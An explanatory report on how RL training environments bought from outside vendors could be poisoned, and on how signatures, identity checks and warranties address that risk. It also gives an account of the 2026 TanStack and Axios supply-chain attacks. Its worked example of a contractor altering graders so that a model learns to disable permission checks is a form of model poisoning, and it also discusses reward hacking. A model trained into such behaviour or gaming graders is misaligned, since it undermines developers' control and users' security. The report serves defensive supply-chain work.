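# Signatures, identity checks and warranties for reinforcement learning environments bought from outside vendors

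## How bought environments reach a training run, and who can alter them

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI model by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting it to repeat what scored well. The model makes these attempts in an environment, a simulated setting with its own files, tools and rules, such as a copy of a software project or a working imitation of a spreadsheet program. AI developers build some environments themselves and buy many others from vendors, outside companies that pay contractors to write much of the material.

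This arrangement gives a fairly large number of strangers some influence over what a model learns. A contributor, meaning anyone who writes or edits part of an environment, could plant a flaw to make the trained model behave as the contributor wants. Security researchers call this poisoning. As of late 2026 nobody has publicly reported a planted flaw in an environment that a developer bought, so anyone judging the danger has to reason from how the trade works and from more or less similar cases. A vendor can tie a delivery to the people behind it by signing its files cryptographically, checking that its contractors are who they claim to be, and giving warranties, which are contractual promises with a remedy if they prove false. How much any of these measures helps depends on who can alter an environment, and when.

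### How a grader teaches

The best public description of the trade is a January 2026 newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, for which Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at environment startups and AI developers. They describe a task as a prompt, which gives the model an objective, and a grader, which is a program or model that scores the attempt.

For a bug-fixing task, for example, the vendor picks a code repository (a project's source files and their change history) and freezes it at a point where a bug makes some of its automatic tests fail. The environment supplies the operating system and the tools for reading, editing and running the code. The prompt is an instruction to fix the bug. When the model stops, the grader runs the tests, and the attempt scores, say, 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.

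During training the model attempts the same task many times. A common family of algorithms, of which GRPO is the usual example, learns by comparing those attempts. In simplified form, each attempt counts for its own score minus the group's average score. If 3 of 64 attempts pass, the average is about 0.05, so each pass counts for about +0.95 and each failure for about −0.05, roughly a twentyfold difference in size. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the moves in the passing attempts more likely. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, each one counts for zero and the model learns nothing. That is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

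Suppose a contributor edits the tests so that they pass only when the fix also switches off a permission check elsewhere in the program. By the same arithmetic as before, the few attempts that happen to disable the check get the +0.95, and the model becomes slightly more likely to disable permission checks. But if no attempt disables the check, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the flaw. The attacker therefore has to pick a behaviour that the model already produces now and then, or write the prompt and files to nudge the model towards it.

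Many tasks, such as making a good slide deck, have no test that can decide whether an attempt succeeded. The newsletter ChinaTalk explained in November 2026 that vendors often hire human experts to write a rubric for such tasks, listing what should earn marks. A language model can then score attempts against the rubric. Someone may be able to tamper with this kind of grader just by changing a sentence in the rubric, without any programming.

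### Who sells environments, and at what price

Barber and Denain divide the sellers into startups that specialise in environments and older data companies, such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mostly human-labelled data and now sell environments as well. The older companies largely offer people. One founder said they are valuable because "they have the guys", meaning that they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says developers also outsource because copying existing websites takes a lot of rote engineering and slows them down.

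Some environment work is moving back in-house. Barber and Denain list the reasons as avoiding the vendor's margin, keeping training priorities confidential, and already having the expertise, but they do not include fear of sabotage.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though especially complex software engineering tasks occasionally cost $20,000. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful replica of a complex product like Slack. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and a researcher at a "neolab" (a young AI developer) had seen deals of $300,000 to $500,000. Exclusive deals, which bar the vendor from selling the same product to anyone else, cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. These figures come from a small number of people describing a secretive trade, although two founders gave the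 exclusivity premium independently. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, an environment startup, that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, which is more than the typical task costs to buy.

Vendors pay most of their income to the people who write the material. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), which relays The Information's reporting on a financial document, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, and paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. The remaining third has to cover quality control and everything else.

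### One product, several models

A vendor can resell an environment at almost no extra cost, and has reason to do so quickly because environments lose value as models improve. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* summarises a Forbes investigation that found American vendors selling standardised "off-the-shelf" data sets that can go to several buyers. The investigation also found the same vendors supplying both American developers and large Chinese technology groups.

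ChinaTalk, writing about the race between the United States and China, found at least nine such vendors that sell to Chinese developers. It says that Mercor sold coding environments to Alibaba, and that AfterQuery, another American vendor, reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annual recurring revenue from Chinese business. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* points out that ChinaTalk's headline estimate of roughly half a billion dollars a year covers data services in general, with no separate number for RL environments. Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, reports that the founders of two rival companies, Micro1 and Scale AI, publicly attacked Mercor's Chinese sales, and that Mercor's chief executive rejected the accusation of helping to copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

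Resale matters much more than nationality to the risk of planted flaws. ChinaTalk relays reports that Chinese developers buy exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they believe those products are known to be good. If so, they are relying on a competitor's purchase instead of inspecting the products themselves, and they inherit any flaws the competitor missed. One altered grader could then affect several models whose developers have no dealings with each other.

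When a vendor sells the same environment to several buyers, each buyer that tests it may notice a problem the others missed. But competing buyers have little reason to share what they find, and Forbes BiH reports that some vendors won't disclose their clients. The vendor may therefore be the only party able to warn everyone who has a copy. Buying exclusive rights would keep a flaw inside one company, although ChinaTalk notes that vendors apply what they learn from an exclusive product to similar ones for other customers, and it seems plausible that they reuse some code too.

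### An invented delivery

No real case is on record, so this example is invented. A vendor delivers 400 coding tasks at $1,000 each, written by 25 contractors, one of whom deliberately alters the graders of 8 tasks.

The numbers are invented, but the price per task is in the middle of the range that Barber and Denain report, and $400,000 is a normal total for a contract. Each contractor writes 16 tasks on average, so the culprit has spoiled about half of his own output and 2% of the delivery. An exclusive deal for the same tasks would cost between $1.6 million and $2 million.

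### The hands a grader passes through

After a contractor writes a grader, several people handle it before it reaches the training run. Vendors assign permissions differently, and the permissions below are inferred from how companies usually build and ship software.

| Whose hands | Can they change a grader? | How many of the 400? |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Yes, while writing the task | Their own, about 16 |
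| Reviewer | Only if the vendor lets reviewers edit as well as approve | Those assigned to them |
| Vendor's engineers | Yes, when they assemble the package | All, and other customers' copies too |
| Operators of the delivery system | Yes, after review is over | All |
| Buyer's engineers | Yes, once the files arrive | All, in the buyer's copy only |

Contractors are the largest group and the one the buyer knows least about. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, reports that Mercor alone works with tens of thousands of experts. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes people joining such platforms through a video interview with an AI avatar that assesses their answers and manner of speaking. One contractor told Bianet that her client sharply cut the time allowed for each task while the project's workforce tripled, and that she lost pay when she ran over. Conditions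 like these produce plenty of careless work, which makes deliberate damage harder to spot.

Reviewers mainly check difficulty and look for reward hacking, in which the model finds a way to score without doing the task, for instance by looking up the real fix in the repository's later history. Neither check is aimed at deliberately wrong graders, but they may catch one anyway. If each of the 8 altered graders passes only fixes that disable the permission check, a second annotator who solves the task without seeing the intended answer will write a proper fix and fail, and somebody will ask why. If the graders instead accept both honest and bad fixes, that annotator will pass and the task will look sound. But the training effect will be weaker, because the model learns the bad fix only to the extent that it happens to produce it about as often as an honest one. The attacker therefore has to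 choose between a stronger effect and a lower risk of detection.

Reviewers also may not read every task. If they examine 40 of the 400 at random, they have about a 57% chance of seeing at least one altered task, and they still have to recognise that it was altered.

Further along the supply chain, fewer people have access, but each can reach more. The vendor's engineers combine the tasks into a package, often a Docker container, which bundles software with everything it needs to run. An outsider who breaks into the vendor's systems might gain the same access as these engineers, and such a break-in is plausible. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed in March 2026 to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. Once packaged, the container sits in a storage service until the buyer downloads it, and anyone who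 can write to that service can replace the files after every reviewer has finished.

The last people who can alter an environment are the buyer's own staff. They have legitimate reasons to edit graders, which often need repair, but the buyer may have misjudged some of them. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company's filing for its stock market listing mentions that someone could seek a job there under a false identity. The filing describes this as a risk of proprietary information being stolen, but an employee who can copy training material may well be able to change it.

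*AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, reports that model developers have started running ablations (training with and without a batch of data to see what it contributes) and that they blacklist suppliers whose data is a mess. But an ablation measures whether the model got better at coding, and 392 sound tasks would probably hide the effect of 8 bad ones. An altered grader can also do damage beyond RL. Developers sometimes use successful attempts from an environment as worked examples in other stages of training, and the altered grader would select the wrong attempts.

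### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A buyer who receives a signed package from a vetted supplier under a good contract has grounds for some confidence. It helps to separate the claims that this confidence might rest on:

- the files are unchanged;
- this company sent them;
- this person wrote them;
- they contain nothing harmful.

In the hypothetical delivery, the files are exactly as the vendor packed them, and the vendor sent them. The contractor on record wrote the 8 altered graders, but the tasks are still harmful.

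Signing lets the buyer check whether the files have changed and which company sent them. The vendor's software runs the package through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the package does. It then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The buyer computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature with a matching public key. If the check succeeds, nobody has altered the files since the signing, and whoever signed them held the vendor's key. This shows that the vendor sent them only if it has kept control of the key. The check would detect files swapped in the storage service, but it would still succeed with the 8 altered graders, because the contractor changed them before the vendor signed the package.

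Identity verification can show that a contractor's account belongs to a real, named person, but not that this person did the writing. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees worried about how a developer can make sure that contractors aren't just using language models, and 硅星人 passes on unconfirmed reports of experts lending their names to machine-generated data. Even honest work may have no single author. Gold describes Mercor's experts writing rubrics after consulting a team of colleagues, and Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* includes Mercor's own description of experts building environments in teams. In the invented delivery, then, verified identities lead to the culprit only if the vendor also recorded who submitted and who edited each grader. Otherwise, the buyer can't tell which of the 25 verified people was responsible.

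Of these tools, only a warranty can address the claim that the files contain nothing harmful. A vendor can promise this in writing, along with any of the other claims. The promise supplies no evidence, and it gives the buyer a remedy only after someone has found the flaw and shown that the promise was false. Suppose the buyer trains on all 400 tasks and then finds the 8 altered graders. If the remedy is a refund, the buyer gets back at most $400,000. By Mechanize's estimate, the buyer has spent about $960,000 on computing for those tasks, and it still has to work out what the model learned from them.

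## Signing an environment delivery with Sigstore

A vendor that signs its 400 tasks needs signatures that a buyer can still check months later, when many of the contractors may have left. Sigstore, an open-source project, can make such signatures, and since 2025 a format built on it has let one signature cover a whole folder of files.

### Hashes and keys

Most of these tools compute a file's fingerprint, or hash, with SHA-256. The hash is a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Two different files could share a hash, but finding such a pair would take around 2^128 attempts, far beyond any computer. A contractor therefore can't write an honest grader and an altered one with the same hash, get the honest one approved and deliver the other.

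The harder part of signing is looking after the keys, a secret one called the private key and a public one that matches it. Sigstore's *Overview* lists three practical weaknesses. The buyer has to know that the public key really belongs to the vendor, the vendor has to guard the private key against loss and theft, and after a theft the vendor has to persuade everybody to accept a new key. An established company can probably manage this for one key, but it would struggle to do so for 25 contractors who work from home and may stay only a few weeks.

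### How Sigstore signs a file

Sigstore removes the long-lived key and ties each signature to an account the signer already has. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, backs the project, and Google, Red Hat and GitHub contribute to it. A contractor who has finished a grader would go through these steps:

1. The contractor runs a signing program, which creates a fresh pair of keys in the computer's memory.
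2. The program opens a login page, and the contractor logs in with an existing account at, say, Google or GitHub. The login provider issues a token, a short signed message containing the account's email address.
3. The program sends the token and the new public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the email address. The certificate lasts only long enough for the contractor to sign.
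4. The program signs the hash of the grader with the private key, then throws the private key away.
5. The program sends the hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a public log, which returns a signed receipt with the time.

Someone who steals the contractor's laptop a month after signing won't find the signing key on it. The certificate will have expired by the time anyone checks the grader, so the buyer needs the time recorded in the Rekor log as evidence that the contractor signed while the certificate was valid.

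Rekor's log is a Merkle tree. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and so on until a single root hash remains. Changing an old entry changes the root, so Rekor's operators can't rewrite one unnoticed as long as somebody keeps comparing the roots over time. According to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*, Purdue University runs a monitor that does this, and anyone else may run one. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor only has to supply the neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root, about 30 in a log of a billion entries.

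The buyer's software then checks that the signature matches the public key in the certificate, that the certificate came from Fulcio and names the expected account, and that Rekor holds the entry. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a successful check guarantees that somebody logged in to that account, through that login provider, at that time, and signed the file. It does not guarantee that this person had any right to the account or should have signed the file, or that the file is "good".

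### One signature for a whole folder

A delivery contains hundreds or thousands of files. If each file is signed separately, somebody could pair this month's prompt with last month's grader, and both signatures would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the same problem with AI models, whose weights have to match their settings and vocabulary files.

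In the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, the signing program hashes every file, lists each file's name with its hash, and signs the list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature goes into a separate file, so the originals don't change. The buyer's program hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. In Red Hat's worked example, a signed model fails the check after one settings file is deleted.

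The signature file holds the list, the signature and whatever the buyer needs to check the signature. This is the certificate and the log receipt if the vendor signed with Sigstore, or the public key or the company's certificates if it signed with its own key.

OMS was designed for models, and sources differ on how far it already extends beyond them. Maruseac and colleagues include datasets among the files that one signature can cover, and speakers at SciPy (2025), a scientific computing conference, presented a way to record models and datasets in a single list. But when Google announced the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025, it described datasets as something for the future. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) did the same. It was published by the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose members include Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft. The difference probably matters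 little to a vendor, because the program hashes whatever folder it receives, and a folder of RL tasks should work as well as a folder of weights. But vendors lack an agreed way to record facts specific to an environment, such as who reviewed a grader and how.

### Who signs with it in 2026

NVIDIA, the largest known user, has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check signatures on its Granite models, though IBM still calls the feature experimental. Google's security team also built a prototype for Kaggle, a site where people share models and datasets.

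No vendor or AI developer appears to have announced that it signs RL environments this way, though some may do so privately, since companies in this trade publish very little about their work. The closest match by name is *ADR 0017 — Sign release tags with keyless Sigstore*, which records the decision of a software project, raes-environment-packs, to sign its releases. That project may have nothing to do with RL.

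NVIDIA's signed "agent skills" are a much closer parallel. A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and reference files that teaches an AI agent to use a tool. It often includes test tasks, which makes it much like a small environment. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* puts signing near the end of the process, after a security scan and a review, and warns that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

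NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* explains that the security scanner skips the folders containing evaluation material, while the signature covers the whole skill. That may be reasonable for a skill, whose evaluation tasks only measure whether it helps. But an RL environment's graders produce the scores the model is trained on, so a vendor that copied this arrangement would sign graders that its scanner had never checked.

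### The invented delivery, signed

Suppose each of the 400 tasks consists of a prompt, a grader and a container image, which makes 1,200 files. The vendor's signing program would produce something like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
tasks/001/prompt.md     3f9a...c2
tasks/001/grader.py     b07e...41
tasks/001/image.tar     88d1...9e
   (1,196 more lines)
tasks/400/image.tar     5c26...f0

delivery:        2026-014
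signed by:       release@vendor.example
login provider:  login.vendor.example
logged at:       2026-09-14 16:02 UTC
```

The first part is the list, and the lines below it sum up who signed it and when. The signature is a short string of characters that only software can read.

A signature does nothing until the buyer decides which signatures to accept. Sigstore's threat model sets out questions that such a rule should answer, including who may sign, which login providers count and how to handle withdrawals. For this delivery a sensible rule might be:

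- The signer is release@vendor.example, logged in through the vendor's own login system.
- The folder contains every file on the list and no others, and all the hashes match.
- The log entry shows that the vendor signed while the certificate was valid.
- The delivery number is the one the buyer expects, and the vendor hasn't withdrawn it.

The signed material includes a delivery number because an old signature stays valid after the vendor replaces a faulty delivery. Without the number, somebody with access to the storage service could put the faulty delivery back, and it would pass every other check. The number prevents this if the buyer knows which one to expect.

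The ban on extra files is easy to turn off by accident. NVIDIA recommends a strict check that fails if anyone has added a file since the signing, but the sample command in its 2026 announcement of signed skills includes an option to ignore unsigned files. With that option, an attacker could tamper with the tests without editing a grader. Pytest, which many Python projects use to run their tests, automatically loads files called conftest.py from the folders it tests. An attacker could add one that changes which tests pass, and all 1,200 original files would still match the list.

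Coding tasks have a similar gap, because they often include a project's change history in a folder called .git. According to its documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the main OMS program, ignores git-related files by default, which is reasonable for a model because its history doesn't affect how it runs. In an RL task, the later history may contain the real fix, so vendors remove it. If the signature doesn't cover .git, somebody could put that history back without invalidating the signature. Packing the whole project into the container image, as in the list above, avoids the problem because the program then treats the image as one file.

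The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that buyers check the signature on download and again just before use. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes software that does the second check on Kubernetes, a common system for running jobs on many computers. The software checks the signature before a job starts and stops the job if the check fails. It was an early version when Sigstore announced it, and it was built for models rather than environments. It acts only on jobs that carry a particular label, so if an engineer forgets the label, the job runs without the check.

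Once the buyer's engineers repair a grader, its hash no longer matches the vendor's list. It is better for the buyer to sign the repaired version and keep the vendor's original next to it than to switch off the check for that task, because without the check nobody would notice a later change. With both versions, anyone investigating a bad grader can see whether the vendor delivered it that way.

### A company signature or one from each contributor

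In NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, customers check every model against a single NVIDIA certificate, and nothing in the check identifies an employee. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore with a shared account, Granite.Preview@ibm.com. By contrast, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), the Kaggle prototype signed each model with the identity of the person who uploaded it, and access controls determined who could sign for an organisation.

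An environment vendor could combine the two approaches. Each contractor signs a task on submitting it, a reviewer signs the same files on approving them, and the company signs the assembled delivery. Software can quickly check the resulting 801 signatures. Sigstore's tools let several parties sign the same container image without changing it, so the signatures don't interfere with one another.

Now suppose the buyer discovers the 8 altered graders. What the signatures reveal depends on who altered them:

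| Who altered the graders | With the company's signature only | With contractors' and reviewers' signatures too |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor who wrote them | The change happened before the vendor signed | The same contractor signed all 8, and reviewers approved them in that state |
| A reviewer | The change happened before the vendor signed | The reviewer's hashes differ from the contractor's |
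| A vendor engineer, while assembling the package | The change happened before the vendor signed | The delivered graders match neither set of signatures |
| Somebody with access to the storage service | The check fails on arrival | The check fails on arrival |

If only the company signs, the buyer can show in a dispute that the flaw came from the vendor and not from the buyer's engineers. But the buyer can't tell whether the vendor's contractor, reviewer or engineer was responsible, and has to rely on the vendor's internal records, which the vendor could have edited.

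Personal signatures also make it easier to find the remaining flaws. A buyer is likely to notice one altered grader first. If only the company signed the delivery, the other 7 could be anywhere among the remaining 399 tasks. Personal signatures let the buyer start with the 15 other tasks that the same contractor signed, which include all 7. If an expert needs an hour per task, checking those 15 takes two days, while checking all 399 would take ten weeks. An attacker could make the search longer by spreading the flaws over several accounts.

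The vendor engineer's case is the only one in the table where personal signatures stop an attack that the company's signature lets through. If the buyer's rule requires the contractor's and reviewer's hashes to match the delivered file, the buyer rejects the altered graders before training on them. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly recommends signing models as early as possible, because an insider could change a model between training and publication.

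This protection depends on who runs the logins. If the vendor runs its contractors' logins, an administrator there could log in and sign as any of them. Under Sigstore's threat model, a compromised login provider can sign anything for every account it controls. If contractors logged in through Google or GitHub instead, the vendor would not control their accounts, but they would probably use their personal email addresses.

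A reviewer's signature on its own shows only that the reviewer's account signed those files. The reviewer may have solved the task without seeing the answer, or may have clicked "approve" after half a minute. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing explicit claims, for example that an item came from a particular process or has a particular property. A reviewer could sign a statement like "I solved this task without seeing the intended answer, and my solution passed." This is much more useful than a signature alone, because a lazy reviewer would have to lie to sign it. If the statement turned out to be false, the buyer could stop trusting that reviewer's other approvals.

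When a reviewer fixes a typo in a grader, its hash changes and the contractor's signature no longer matches. The vendor then has to send the grader back for a new signature or keep every signed version so that an investigator can compare them. Keeping every version is more informative and takes little storage because graders are small, but the buyer has to accept files that the contractor never signed, which lets a dishonest reviewer's changes through. If the vendor keeps only the last version, the signature on a bad grader will sometimes belong to a reviewer who only fixed a typo.

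### What a valid signature leaves open

OMS covers the files in the folder, but an environment may depend on things outside it. A setup script might download a software package each time the environment starts. The signature covers the script but not the package, so whoever controls the package can change it after signing. The vendor can write the package's expected hash into the script, or put everything into the container image and cut the environment off from the internet. Either measure ensures that the environment gets the same package each time, but the package may have been malicious from the beginning, as in the 2026 attack on TanStack, where malware carried valid attestations.

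A signature gives less assurance when a grader calls an outside model. Suppose a grader sends the model's slide deck and a rubric to a language model on another company's server. The signature covers the rubric and the language model's name, but the company can replace the model behind that name, and the scores will change even though the signed files do not. If the vendor runs the server, someone there could change how the grader scores halfway through a training run. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes that model providers sign each answer together with a hash of the model that produced it. That would reveal a replacement, but the proposal is one author's draft, it expired on 2 October 2026, and Sharif writes that no production system works this way. It is simpler for the buyer to run the grading model on its own computers from signed weights, if it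 can find an open model that grades well enough.

If five contractors share one team login, a signature made with it doesn't show which of them signed. A stolen password can also let someone else sign as the account's owner. Sigstore recommends a second login factor, such as a physical security key, but says its login protocol can't check whether an account has one. A vendor that runs its own login system can require it. A second factor doesn't prove that the account holder is who they claim to be, and some companies have hired remote workers who used false identities.

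The contractor in the invented delivery doesn't need to exploit any of these gaps. He logs in to his own account and signs his own 16 tasks, and the reviewer approves them after running the tests and seeing them pass. Every signature is valid and every hash matches. In its announcement, Google promises that users can trust a signed model, assuming the training infrastructure is "trustworthy and not compromised". For a bought environment, that infrastructure effectively includes the contractors.

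Signing leaves evidence that the signer will find hard to explain away. He could claim that somebody else used his account, but the log would help to test that claim, since it records when each signature was made and he could have checked it for entries he didn't recognise. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* presents the log partly as a defence against a rogue insider who releases something under the company's name. This defence works when the insider makes an extra signature that somebody notices, but not when a poisoned file goes out in the expected release.

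### Names in a public log

Personal signatures made through Sigstore's public service would make the signers' email addresses public. Each signer's certificate contains their address. Fulcio publishes every certificate it issues, and Rekor stores the certificate again with each signature. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that nobody can change or remove an entry later.

The log would permanently show the addresses of all 25 contractors, how many of the 400 tasks each one signed, and when they signed them. Competitors could use it as a recruitment list, a serious problem for vendors whose main asset is the people they can put on a project. Contractors who work for several vendors, or who do this work after another job, might object even more strongly.

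Customers' names are easier to keep out of the public log. A normal entry contains a hash of the signed material, so a stranger can't tell from it what the files are or who bought them. But when an automated process signs, the identity in the certificate can include the process's web address, which would reveal the customer if the project is named after them. Rekor can also store complete signed statements, so a statement that names the company receiving the delivery would be public. Anyone who obtains a leaked task can also hash it, look it up and learn who signed it and when.

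The simplest way to avoid this is to skip the public log. OMS accepts ordinary company keys and certificates, and the vendor can give the buyer its certificate directly. But the vendor must then guard a long-lived key again, and a thief who copies it can sign packages without leaving a public record.

Alternatively, the vendor can run its own private copies of Fulcio and Rekor. OMS supports this, and the software company SUSE publishes instructions for connecting its products to such an installation. Petrov (2026) describes some of the extra work. Every computer that checks signatures needs a file listing the certificates to trust, and every computer that signs needs one listing the addresses of the services. Somebody has to update both files whenever keys or addresses change. Petrov distributes them with The Update Framework because it also protects against an attacker who substitutes a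 false file or sends an outdated one.

A private log also has fewer people watching it. On the public service, five keyholders from different companies and universities control the root of trust, and at least three must sign to change it. A vendor that runs a private installation controls all of it. If someone discovered a poisoned grader, the vendor would have a motive to alter the record, and according to Sigstore's threat model, someone who controls both the log and its monitors can change old entries unnoticed.

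The buyer can guard against this with little effort by saving the log's signed root hash with each delivery. The root is a single number, and the buyer can't learn anything about other customers from it. If the vendor later rewrites an entry, the log will no longer be consistent with the saved root. The buyer has to ask for this at the start, because a root saved after a dispute begins can't be used to detect earlier changes.

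A vendor could also give contractors numbered accounts, such as c017@vendor.example, and keep the list of names to itself. The buyer could still pull every task that c017 signed without learning who c017 is, and the contract could require the vendor to disclose the name if a grader was found to be poisoned. This seems the best compromise for most deliveries. However, the vendor would again control its contractors' logins, so the buyer would have to decide whether it worries more about a rogue contractor or a rogue administrator.

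Hashes can also help with the resale problem. If the vendor sold the 8 graders to several competing developers, it could send all of them the 8 hashes. Each developer could then search its own files for matches without learning who else had bought the tasks or seeing any file it didn't already own. The search would miss any copy the vendor had adapted for a particular customer, because changing even one space changes the hash.

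## The 2026 TanStack attack: malicious packages with valid attestations

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, all with valid signed records of where they came from. TanStack is an open-source project that makes tools for building websites. The attacker wanted passwords and, as far as anyone knows, had no interest in training data, but a vendor's automated deliveries might work much like TanStack's automated releases. TanStack published a detailed account of how the attacker took over its releases.

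### How TanStack releases its software

TanStack distributes its packages through npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. When a maintainer accepts a code change, GitHub's automation service starts a release workflow, a script that tests the code, builds the packages and uploads them. npm accepts uploads from this particular workflow, which proves its identity with a short-lived token, much as a contractor using Sigstore proves theirs by logging in. With this method, which npm calls trusted publishing, the workflow has no stored npm password.

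Each package comes with a provenance attestation, a signed statement of how it was built. The attestation lists the build service, the source repository and the workflow that ran. Its format comes from SLSA, a set of graded standards for building software securely and recording the process.

### How the attacker got in

According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attacker proposed a change to the project's code at about 10:49 UTC that morning. One of the project's automatic checks ran the proposed code without waiting for a maintainer's approval, and the code left tampered files in a store that the release workflow also reads. By 11:31 the attacker had emptied the proposal and closed it, so anyone who looked at it later would have seen no changes.

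Nothing more happened until 19:15, when a maintainer accepted a legitimate bug fix from another contributor. This started the release workflow, which loaded the tampered files and ran the attacker's code. The code took the workflow's token and uploaded malicious packages directly to npm. Another legitimate fix, accepted about a minute later, started a second run, which published the rest. The tests failed in both runs, so the workflow skipped its own publishing step, but the attacker's code didn't need that step to publish.

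Anyone who checked one of these packages would have found a correct signature and accurate information showing the usual publisher, the right repository and the right workflow. The attacker hadn't edited the publishing workflow, according to the official security advisory, OSV's *Malware in @tanstack/* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026). An attestation records which process produced a package, and the attacker was working inside that process.

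The contents did look odd. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, compared a clean version of one package with a malicious one. The malicious version had 124 files instead of 101 and was 3.7 times as large when unpacked. One large file was outside the folders the package declares as its contents. But none of these oddities would make a signature check fail.

When a developer installed one of the packages, the malware collected passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm. It then tried to publish infected versions of any packages the victim maintained. SLSA's maintainers count more than 170 affected packages, including some from the French AI developer Mistral. Kurmi attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP, which had also compromised LiteLLM, a popular AI software package, in March.

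The malware also reached companies that had no part in making TanStack. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack*, it infected two OpenAI employees' devices and took some credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI replaced its signing certificates and, in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), asked Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. It found no evidence that anyone had altered its software. The attack also hit the software company Grafana Labs, but according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the damage stayed within its GitHub environment.

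### Who noticed, and how fast

Outsiders found the attack before TanStack, which had no alerts on its own releases. TanStack's postmortem says they took about 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the first public report at around 19:50, half an hour after the first malicious upload. The postmortem also credits the discovery to Kurmi, who works for the security company StepSecurity, in one place and to a GitHub user called carlini in another.

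The first report listed 14 of the 42 packages. TanStack's team took until about 21:00 to scan all 295 of its packages and determine which were affected. They couldn't withdraw most of the bad versions themselves, because npm doesn't let a project remove a package that others depend on. People could still install the malware until npm's security staff removed it.

According to the postmortem, the team was lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, which made the attack easy to notice. TanStack thinks a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. The team also points out that once npm trusts a workflow, any code running inside it can publish without anyone reviewing the individual releases.

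### What SLSA's maintainers say provenance can do

Kurmi described the attestations as meeting SLSA's Build Level 3, but the maintainers of SLSA say in their response that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs a record linking the package to its source. An outsider who uploads an impostor package can't produce that record. Level 3 also isolates builds, so that they can't tamper with one another or reach the signing credentials. A service that met Level 3 would have blocked the attacker's route.

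This defence seems fair but limited. The maintainers say that isolation doesn't show whether the source code was written with good intentions. They also explain that projects on GitHub currently reach Level 3 by running a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so everyone has to trust whoever controls the shared workflow. Reaching Level 3 would make a vendor much harder for an outsider to break into, but the vendor would be just as exposed to a contractor who writes a bad grader.

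SLSA normally advises users to check that a package came from the expected builder, rather than merely that it has some valid attestation. The maintainers concede that this check would have passed here. They suggest several additions:

- **Watching for releases from failed runs.** Both malicious runs ended in failure, yet packages came out of them. The maintainers think an alert on this would have caught the attack within minutes. It would not catch an attacker whose code leaves the tests passing.
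- **Independent rebuilding.** Somebody else builds the package from the same source on separate computers and compares the results. The tampered files were in TanStack's own store, so a rebuild elsewhere would not have included them.
- **Source attestations.** These record whether a second person reviewed each change before the project accepted it. They would have done little for TanStack, because the attacker's code never entered the project's main source. They are more relevant to a vendor, whose contractors write the source.

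### Axios, where the attestation was missing

Six weeks earlier, on 31 March, another attacker had published two malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript package that about 174,000 other packages depend on. This attacker didn't use the project's release workflow.

The lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, described the deception in an account that Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list. Somebody posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting. During the meeting he saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, which gave the attacker remote control of his machine and access to his npm account. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers were a North Korean group known as UNC1069.

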